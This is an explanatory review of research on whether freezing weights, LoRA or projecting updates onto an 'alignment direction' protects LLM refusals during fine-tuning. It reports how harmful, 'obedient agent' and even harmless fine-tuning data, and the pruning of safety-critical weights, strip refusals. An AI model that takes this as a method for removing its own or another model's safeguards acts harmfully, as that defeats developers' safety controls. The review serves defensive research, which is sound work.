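# Whether restricting which weights fine-tuning can change protects safety training

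## What fine-tuning changes in a safety-trained model

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or customer. As a side effect, the model often starts to answer harmful requests that it used to decline, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. One proposed remedy is to limit which of the model's weights fine-tuning can change. Researchers disagree about whether this works, and much of the disagreement is about how a model stores its safety behavior.

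A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the lists by large grids of weights called matrices. It then outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights, none of which is labeled with its purpose.

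Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights until it predicts ordinary text well. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. If a user asks how to launder money, for example, the model replies that it cannot help. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta used example dialogues and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. Safety training changes the same weights that the model uses for grammar and arithmetic rather than adding a separate filter, and later fine-tuning changes them again.

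The update is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before it. With θ for the original weights and Δθ for the update, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that maximizes

Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ),

summed over the training examples. In words, it makes the wanted answers as probable as it can. If no training example contains a harmful request, nothing in that sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse one. Any update that improves the wanted answers will do, whatever it does to refusals.

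### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. They ran full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, on Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, which let them only upload data and choose the number of passes over it. They collected 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

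| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The "obedient agent" examples train the model to introduce itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers to innocent requests with a promise of obedience. They would have been even harder to catch because they contain no toxic text.

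Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers. Qi and colleagues removed the safety-related examples before training, so these runs represent a developer who hasn't thought about safety. The damage was smaller and depended on the training settings. After training on Alpaca, Llama reached 16.1% with the officially recommended settings, but 46.4% with a larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and smaller batches of examples.

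Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. The model may forget its safety training as new training overwrites it, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that practice at complying erodes refusal. If overwriting is the cause, preventing changes to the right weights should help, but if complying and refusing depend on the same weights, a restriction that preserves refusals may also keep the model from learning the task.

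Later work has not overturned the result for harmful data, but its results for harmless data are more mixed. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer Llama and Qwen models on a cleaned version of Alpaca as a control. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the models' average harmfulness afterwards was between 1.00 and 1.13 on a five-point scale, where 1 is a clear refusal. But in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the safety score of Qwen3-8B fell from about 5 to below 1 during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on specially selected harmless recordings raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs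 Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes over harmless data and then fell, and one Qwen model ended up safer than it began. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals, but how much depends heavily on the model, the data and the length of training.

### Ways to restrict an update

Take a single weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning replaces it with W' = W + ΔW, and ΔW can be anything.

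A mask restricts which entries of the matrix can change. It is a grid M of zeros and ones, the same size as W, and fine-tuning produces W' = W + M ⊙ ΔW, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A zero in the mask freezes the corresponding weight. An all-zero mask freezes the whole matrix, and using one for every matrix in a layer freezes the layer. The mask doesn't limit how far the unfrozen weights can move. How well it protects safety training therefore depends on which weights it freezes, and the proposals mostly choose those that refusals seem to depend on.

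A projection restricts the direction of the change. In a model with two weights, an update might raise the first by 3 and the second by 1. If the forbidden direction is the one that raises both weights equally, the update splits into a part along that direction, (2, 2), and a remainder, (1, −1). The projection removes the first part and keeps the remainder, so both weights still change, but in opposite directions. A projection can also keep only the part along an approved direction. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, with millions of weights instead of two.

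Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it to save memory and storage, with no thought of safety. It leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

W' = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which changes the size of the update but not how many numbers A and B hold.

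All 16.8 million entries of W' can differ from those of W, even though LoRA trains only 0.4% as many numbers. The product BA is as large as W, and each of its entries is a sum of eight products of one number from B and one from A. In general none of these sums is zero. LoRA freezes the original weights by storing them unchanged, but the model computes with W + BA. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can add BA into W before deployment and keep a single matrix of the usual size.

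LoRA cannot set all those changes independently. For an input x, the update adds B(Ax) to the layer's output, and Ax is a list of eight numbers, so fine-tuning can change how the layer responds to x only through those numbers. If A maps an input to zero, the layer's output for that input is the same as before fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structure. It is less clear whether LoRA's constraint limits the harm. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, although its matrices allow ranks up to 12,288. An update of such low rank may also be enough to make a model unlearn a refusal.

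Developers can combine these restrictions, for instance by applying LoRA to some matrices and freezing the rest. The choice of matrices also affects how well the model learns. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA on a model's attention matrices, which move information between words, with LoRA on its feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately. The attention-only version learned less well, even with about the same number of trainable values (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). The number of trainable values is therefore a poor guide to how much a restriction limits learning.

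### Who is doing the fine-tuning

Any of these restrictions can look strong or useless depending on who trains the model and what that person wants.

Some customers have harmless data. A company that turns a general model into a tutor for high school students, for example, would be glad to keep the model's refusals and has no reason to work around a restriction on which weights can change. The restriction only has to prevent accidental damage to the safety training, and it can do this whether the company trains the model on its own machines or pays a provider to do it.

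A customer with harmful intent who uses a fine-tuning service is a harder case. Large providers commonly offer such services, according to *DataShield* (2026). The provider trains its own model on the customer's data and keeps the weights. *Antibody* (2026) describes a setting in which the provider fully controls training, but the customer's dataset may contain harmful examples, by intent or by accident. The customer cannot remove a restriction on which weights can change, but can search for data that damage the safety training despite it.

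Anyone who holds the weights, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model, can ignore a restriction on which ones fine-tuning changes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that such a person controls the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers who publish weights can no longer see what users do with them and cannot take them back. *SDD* (2025) concludes that limits on an attacker's training are ineffective in this setting and that any defense must be built into the model before release. Protection then depends on tamper resistance, which is how well safety behavior survives deliberate changes to the weights.

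### Measuring refusals and usefulness

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. They use this term even when the training data were harmless and no one was attacking the model. Qi and colleagues computed the rate on AdvBench's 520 requests by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.6% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, it was 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.2% for Llama. The same Alpaca-tuned Llama model had a rate of 16.1% on the 330-instruction test, so rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

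The second measure is utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, including the one the customer wanted fine-tuning for. An attack success rate means little without it. A restriction so tight that the model learns nothing would preserve every refusal, but the fine-tuning would be useless to the customer. The attack success rate can just as easily overstate the danger. If training leaves a model able to produce only gibberish, a search for refusal phrases finds none and counts the model as fully compromised, even though it couldn't help anyone do harm.

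GPT-3.5 Turbo did not collapse in this way. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, fell only from 8.00 to 7.46. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even under that condition, each of the 21 open-weight models tested scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack.

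Comparisons between kinds of fine-tuning need the same care. Qi and colleagues also tried LoRA on Llama-2-7b-Chat. With 100 harmful examples, it removed refusals as thoroughly as full fine-tuning did (80.6% against 80.0% of answers with the worst score), and with Alpaca it did more damage (25.2% against 16.1%). These results suggest that a low rank does not protect refusals by itself. But the Alpaca runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and Qi and colleagues did not match them on how well each had learned Alpaca, so the LoRA run may have done more damage because it trained more aggressively. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should fix a capability goal first and compare safety only then. This is feasible at least for LoRA, which Thinking Machines found learns as well as full fine-tuning on small to medium datasets. Restrictions on where or how the weights move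 should be judged by whether they preserve refusals better than full fine-tuning does at equal task performance.

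## The case for freezing the weights that carry safety

If refusals depend on a small set of weights that researchers can find, a provider can freeze those weights and let fine-tuning change the rest. The model can still learn the customer's task because nearly all of its weights remain free to change. Most of the evidence that such a set exists comes from experiments that delete weights and check which abilities disappear.

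### Isolating the safety-critical weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that contribute only to safety. These are hard to isolate because refusing also takes ordinary skills. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and write a suitable reply.

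They used the versions of Llama-2-chat with 7 and 13 billion weights and prepared two sets of examples. The safety set paired harmful requests from AdvBench with refusals that the 7B model had written. The utility set came from Alpaca, with the safety-related examples filtered out. For each weight w and each example, they computed

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|.

L is the model's loss on the example, −log p(answer | prompt), which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, which changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. This is an estimate because the gradient also changes as w changes. Wei and colleagues took the absolute value of this estimate for each example before averaging, so a weight that helps with one refusal and hurts another still counts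 as important.

A high score on the safety set doesn't show that a weight is specific to refusing, since the model may need the same weight to write any sentence at all. So they ranked the weights in each row of each matrix twice, by safety score and by utility score. They took the top q% by safety and discarded any that were also in the top p% by utility. The result of this set difference is their set of safety-critical weights. (They call each weight a "neuron", a word that most other researchers use for a whole row or column of a matrix.)

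Suppose a row has five weights with the made-up gradients below, and p and q are both 40%, so each list holds two weights.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on refusals | Safety score | Gradient on ordinary answers | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| b | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| d | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
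| e | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The top two weights by safety are a and b, and the top two by utility are a and d. The set difference discards a and leaves b. Weight c has the steepest gradient on refusals, but it is already so close to zero that deleting it would change little. Weight a matters more to refusals than b does, but deleting it would damage ordinary answers even more.

Wei and colleagues then deleted the safety-critical weights. With p and q both set to 5%, this removed 2.41% of the weights they examined in Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to 92%. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of reading and reasoning fell from 0.58 to 0.51. In the 13B model, removing 1.72% of the weights raised the attack success rate to 96%.

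Even smaller deletions left the model vulnerable to adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that an attacker optimizes to defeat refusals. With 0.86% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused 94% of plain requests and its accuracy stayed at 0.58, but it answered 97% of requests that came with such a suffix.

In the 92% case, the fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 is larger than it looks. Three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer about four, so guessing would score roughly 0.38 on average. The model therefore lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

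The researchers also removed low-rank components instead of single weights. They found the directions in each matrix's output that matter most for refusals, excluded any part along the directions that matter most for ordinary answers, and subtracted the rest from the matrix. Changes of rank below 100, about 2.5% of the 4,096 available, could seriously damage safety. In one example, they removed six refusal directions while protecting 96 directions used for ordinary answers. The attack success rate reached 71% on plain requests and 97% with adversarial suffixes, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

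### The weights that refusals share with other abilities

This approach works only with the set difference, which excludes weights that also matter for utility. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores without that exclusion, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the top safety direction of the 4,096 in a matrix cut accuracy to 0.38. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing are therefore also ones the model needs for language in general.

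They measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights that two lists share by the number that appear in either. In the example above, the lists {a, b} and {a, d} share one weight out of three, an index of 0.33. For the top 5% of safety and utility weights in Llama-2-7b-Chat, the index varied widely between layers and was lower in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. If that model has weights that matter for safety but not for utility, they are more likely to be in the feed-forward matrices.

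Some weights matter for both safety and other tasks, which makes it hard to choose what to freeze. Freezing only the weights specific to safety lets fine-tuning change the shared ones, some of which matter more for refusals than the frozen weights do. But freezing the shared weights too may keep the model from learning its new task.

Deletion experiments cannot show which danger is greater. They show that refusals stop when certain weights are removed, but freezing those weights won't preserve refusals if fine-tuning disrupts other weights that refusals also need. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical and found that this resisted only very light fine-tuning. Other researchers have reported better results with different selections of weights.

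### Do other methods find the same weights?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched for whole rows and columns of weights, which they call neurons. They gave the model a harmful query, switched off one neuron and measured how much the layer's output changed. A neuron counted as a safety neuron only if the change exceeded a fixed threshold for every query in their collection. They then switched off the safety neurons in three models, about 0.5% of all neurons, and, as a control, the same number of random ones.

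| Model | Attack success, intact | Safety neurons off | Random neurons off | Capability score, intact → safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 4.2% | 87.2% | 6.0% | 36.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 82.8% | 21.9% | 70.6 → 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% | 86.5% | 38.6% | 51.4 → 50.3 |

The control rules out the possibility that any damage of this size would stop the models from refusing. The capability score, an average of a knowledge test and a math test, shows that the models were still coherent.

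Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, start from the hypothesis that safety training only teaches a model whether to fulfill or refuse a request and gives it a few stock phrases for refusing. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so. Choosing between two options is a simple task, so a small part of the network should be able to handle it.

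To test this, they scored each unit (a neuron or channel) by how much its activity varies on safety data and on utility data, scaled by the size of its outgoing weights. They ranked the units by the difference between the two scores and pruned those most specific to safety. Removing 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7b-Chat raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% and lowered average accuracy from 58.3% to 56.9%. Removing 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the attack success rate from 29% to 93% and lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%. These attack success rates are for requests without a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the user's message. With a system prompt, the pruned Llama 2 answered only 19% of harmful requests, so the pruning had left much of its caution intact.

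*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tested its candidate neurons with activation patching, which copies the activity of chosen neurons from one run of a model into another and measures how the behavior changes. This can show what the neurons cause, as well as what fails without them. Across Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, about 5% of the neurons accounted for more than 90% of the effect of safety training. The neurons selected by the methods of Wei and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues were not effective in the same test.

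Several groups agree that a small part of the network is responsible for refusals, but they disagree about which part. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons in the attention matrices, where Wei and colleagues had found safety and utility more entangled. This disagreement matters more for freezing than for theory, because a provider has to choose which weights to freeze, and knowing how many there are doesn't help with that choice.

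Zhao and colleagues compared English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that the safety neurons of any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. A provider who froze only the neurons found with English requests might therefore leave refusals in Thai exposed. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports a more hopeful result, that several languages share some safety neurons. Suppressing these shared neurons weakened safety across languages with less training data, and training them improved it.

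### Freezing whole layers

Freezing entire layers avoids having to pick out individual weights. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a few adjacent layers in the middle of a model that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The evidence comes from how the model's internal vectors change as a request passes through. To locate the boundaries of this group, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers and counted how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. If scaling up a layer's weights makes the model refuse more of these questions, the layer probably contributes to refusing.

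Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) freezes the safety layers and trains the others. Its developers report that it preserves much of the model's safety, performs about as well on tasks as full fine-tuning and needs less computation. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) notes that the tests used ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, which teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. The tests did not include an attacker who knows which layers are frozen, so the results apply mainly to customers who aren't trying to defeat the restriction.

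Newer models also have layers that are unusually sensitive to scaling. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%. Layer 13 had the largest effect on refusals in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 did in Qwen2.5. They used the sensitive layer to screen training data instead of freezing it, arguing that freezing limits how well a model can adapt.

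Their search began at the eleventh layer because earlier work had suggested that the first layers play no role in recognizing harm. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the early layers do matter. Switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers was almost enough to break Llama 2's refusals, although Llama 3 took the first sixteen, which include layer 13.

An experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) also suggests that early layers matter for safety. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten "identity-shifting" examples, the kind of data that Qi and colleagues used to turn a model into an obedient agent. Without freezing, the model answered 99.80% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six to 1.15%.

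This result is remarkable because the data was meant to remove refusals, but it has two possible explanations. Refusals may depend on the bottom six layers, or the frozen model may have learned less from the ten examples. Checking whether it still adopted the new identity would help distinguish these explanations. The examples teach nothing a customer would pay for, so the rates also don't show how much freezing would reduce task performance.

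*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested layer freezing on six safety-trained models from four families. Refusal was localized in these models, and freezing layers up to the relevant depth helped protect four of them when there was little harmful data. With a hundred harmful examples, the protection failed on all six.

### Strengthening safety neurons before fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues' training method, SN-Tune, reverses the usual plan by training only the safety neurons on refusals and freezing everything else. One pass over 50 documents cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 65.5% to 2.0%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). The model's scores on general tests didn't fall. In Llama-2-7B, which had no prior safety training, the rate fell from 98.8% to 5.3%. Training a very small set of neurons is therefore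 enough to install refusals, although this doesn't prove that ordinary safety training puts refusals in the same neurons.

Later fine-tuning can easily undo the refusals that SN-Tune adds. SN-Tune cut Mistral's attack success rate on direct requests from 36% to 0%, but the rate rose to 72% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harmless set of grade-school math problems. Zhao and colleagues blamed overlap between the safety neurons and "foundation neurons", which they identified by running the same search on Wikipedia text. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the foundation neurons, including any that are also safety neurons.

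RSN-Tune, the robust version, therefore strengthens only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. The customer then fine-tunes the model, and the method, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, freezes nothing during that step. The protection relies on fine-tuning changing little in the neurons that general language doesn't use.

| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | Llama-2-7b-Chat: attack success | Llama-2-7b-Chat: math score | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: math score |
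|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 41% | 26.5 | 79% | 63.4 |
| SN-Tune first | 38% | 27.2 | 72% | 61.8 |
| RSN-Tune first | 26% | 26.2 | 41% | 63.2 |

The math scores are nearly equal, so the gain in safety did not come from learning less. But the Llama model answered none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and a quarter of them afterwards, even with RSN-Tune. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to having too few safety neurons outside the foundation set. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that switching off the safety neurons barely affects general ability. It also points to the overlap between safety and general ability that Wei and colleagues had found with a different method. All of these runs used harmless data. A later, independent test of RSN-Tune used open-weight models, where an attacker controls the training.

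### Freezing units during harmless fine-tuning

Li and Kim's experiments come closest to a fair test of freezing for an ordinary customer. They first traced how fine-tuning on Dolly changed the role of each unit in Llama 2. More than half of the safety-critical units became what they call "complex" units, which serve both safety and utility, and some complex units came to serve only utility. On their account, the model learns a new task partly by reusing units that had supported refusals, and freezing them should prevent this.

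The experiments used two settings. The lighter one froze all the safety-critical units and the top 6% of the complex units, after a first pass of training with every complex unit frozen. The heavier one froze all the units of both kinds throughout. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score when the models were tested on the 330 harmful instructions collected by Qi and colleagues.

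| Model and data | Before | Full fine-tuning | Lighter freezing | Heavier freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many passes over the data, so that they fit the training examples at least as closely as the fully fine-tuned models did. On ten general tests, the frozen models never scored more than 1.1 points below the fully fine-tuned ones. Llama 3's score on GSM8K fell from 75.6 to 66.9 after full fine-tuning on Dolly, and to 68.4 with freezing. When the training data is harmless, freezing can therefore preserve refusals better than full fine-tuning, with about the same task performance.

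Which units are frozen seems to matter, as well as how many. After fine-tuning on Dolly, 27.2% of Llama 2's answers received the worst score with LoRA, compared with 9.0% with the heavier freezing, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. Differences in training settings may explain part of the gap, as with Qi and colleagues' LoRA runs.

The results give weaker support to the idea that safety is concentrated in a few weights. The heavier setting gave the best protection in every row of the table, but it froze nearly three-quarters of Llama 2's units, because complex units make up about 71% of the model. The complex category also holds every unit that the pruning tests did not classify as safety, utility or neither, so it may include many units that have little bearing on refusals.

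Freezing also protected Llama 3 less than Llama 2. In Llama 2, the heavier setting prevented about three-quarters of the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. In Llama 3, it prevented about a fifth of the damage from Alpaca and about two-fifths of the damage from Dolly, even though Li and Kim had also frozen the first 12 of the model's 32 layers to save computation. They suspect that Llama 3 is more fragile because it processes the intention behind a harmful request instead of refusing outright. If so, its refusals depend on more of its general understanding, and freezing a small set of units would protect less of what produces them.

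## The case for confining updates to safe directions

Freezing individual weights works best if each weight matters either to refusals or to other abilities, but many weights seem to matter to both. Other researchers therefore assume that refusals depend on combinations of weights. On this view, a provider can let almost every weight change as long as it blocks the combined changes that weaken refusals.

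### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its tendency to refuse is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. The safety direction is then u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Fine-tuning on a customer's data changes the weights by (−2, −1), which lowers the tendency to refuse by 2. The table compares four ways to restrict this update.

| Restriction | Resulting update | Change in tendency to refuse |
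|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −1) | −2.0 |
| Freeze w₁ | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| Freeze w₂ | (−2, 0) | −1.2 |
| Remove the part along u | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Keep only the part along u | (−1.2, −1.6) | −2.0 |

Freezing one weight prevents only some of the damage, because the other weight also affects refusals. Freezing both would prevent all learning. Removing the part of the update along u prevents the damage and still lets both weights change.

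To find the part along u, multiply the update by u entry by entry and add the results: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2. Then multiply u by that number, which gives (−1.2, −1.6). The matrix P = uuᵀ does both steps at once, so PΔ is the part of an update Δ along u, and Δ − PΔ is the remainder. For several directions, stored as the columns of a matrix V, the formula is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

As *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) explains, PΔ is the closest approximation to Δ that uses only the directions in V.

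The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to choose the directions and decide whether to keep or remove them. In the last row of the table, for example, keeping only the part along u preserves all of the damage, because this update points backward along u and a projection keeps movement in either direction.

### Keeping updates along the alignment direction

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take their directions from models that developers have already published. Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model, which has had only pretraining, and as a chat model. For each layer, they compute

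V = W_chat − W_base.

This difference, often called the alignment direction, includes everything that Meta's later training changed, such as how the model holds a conversation and when it refuses. Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that LoRA fine-tuning becomes unsafe when its update points away from V.

Safe LoRA runs after ordinary LoRA training. It projects each layer's update onto V and measures the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It replaces the original update with the projected one only if the similarity is below a threshold. The method needs no safety data or extra training.

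The exact formula for P leaves every update unchanged if V is a square matrix whose columns cover every direction, because every update already lies within those directions. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method, avoids this problem by keeping only enough of V's dominant directions to account for 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used a faster substitute, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This substitute also rescales the update, favoring directions in which Meta's later training changed the weights most, so it isn't strictly a projection.

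They tested the method on 100 harmful examples, on Alpaca, and on a mix of the same 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogues to summarize. The task score is MT-Bench (out of 10) for the first two datasets and word overlap with reference summaries (out of 100) for the third.

| Model and data | Attack success before | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
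| Llama 2, harmful only | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama 3, harmful only | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama 2, summaries and harmful | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3, summaries and harmful | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4 → 49.0 |
| Gemma, summaries and harmful | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% | 50.0 → 46.5 |

The results on purely harmful data are weak evidence for the method, because discarding the update would have produced the same result. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in those runs, and Llama 2 ended with the same attack success rate as before fine-tuning and almost the same MT-Bench score (6.34 against 6.31).

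The summarization runs are better evidence because the model did learn the task. Llama 2 scored 34 before fine-tuning and 49.8 after fine-tuning with Safe LoRA, which projected the updates in only seven layers, about 11% of the total. But Hsu and colleagues didn't compare this with deleting the updates in those seven layers, so the gain may come from making the update smaller rather than from changing its direction. Independent researchers have since tested Safe LoRA.

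A provider also has to decide how many layers to project. When Hsu and colleagues raised the share of harmful data from 10% to 30% and then 50%, they raised the number of projected layers from 7 to 18 and then 34, and attack success stayed between 9% and 12%. A provider wouldn't know that share in advance, but might be able to infer it from the gap between each update and its projection, which was largest after training on purely harmful data. However, the researchers' measure of this gap also grows with the size of the update, so aggressive training on harmless data could look suspicious too.

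### Penalizing movement away from the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same weight difference but apply the restriction during training. They argue that projecting some layers afterwards disrupts features that the layers learned together. AsFT instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW − PΔW‖.

The penalty grows with the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the penalty's strength. An update can still move perpendicular to that direction if the improvement on the task outweighs the penalty.

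Yang and colleagues base this on what they call the "narrow safety basin". They moved the weights of three models in different directions and measured how far the weights could move before the model became unsafe. The models stayed safe 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data. For Llama 2, the limits were 0.129 and 0.010.

The harmful direction was also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. This is weak evidence that the two are specially related, because almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Random directions also had a similarity close to zero (0.0085). A direction learned from harmless data could be just as perpendicular, so the experiment doesn't show that perpendicular movement is generally harmful.

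AsFT nevertheless did well when its developers tested it. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from AGNEWS, a news classification task.

| Model | Harmful answers: LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Accuracy: LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 26.4% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 92.3% |
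| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 49.2% | 8.4% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 32.0% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% | 86.6% |

When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 46.8% of test requests after ordinary LoRA, 20.0% after Safe LoRA and 6.0% after AsFT. In fine-tuning on GSM8K's math problems, AsFT cut harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised math accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. AsFT worked well with values of λ between 0.1 and 10.

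To check that the direction mattered, Yang and colleagues reversed the penalty so that it discouraged movement along the alignment direction. Harmful answers stayed frequent at every value of λ. However, the amount of restriction could also explain this result. If very little of an ordinary update lies along the alignment direction, the reversed penalty hardly restricts the update, while the original penalty restricts nearly all of it. A penalty on the whole update, whatever its direction, would have been a better control.

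### Keeping new features away from safety features

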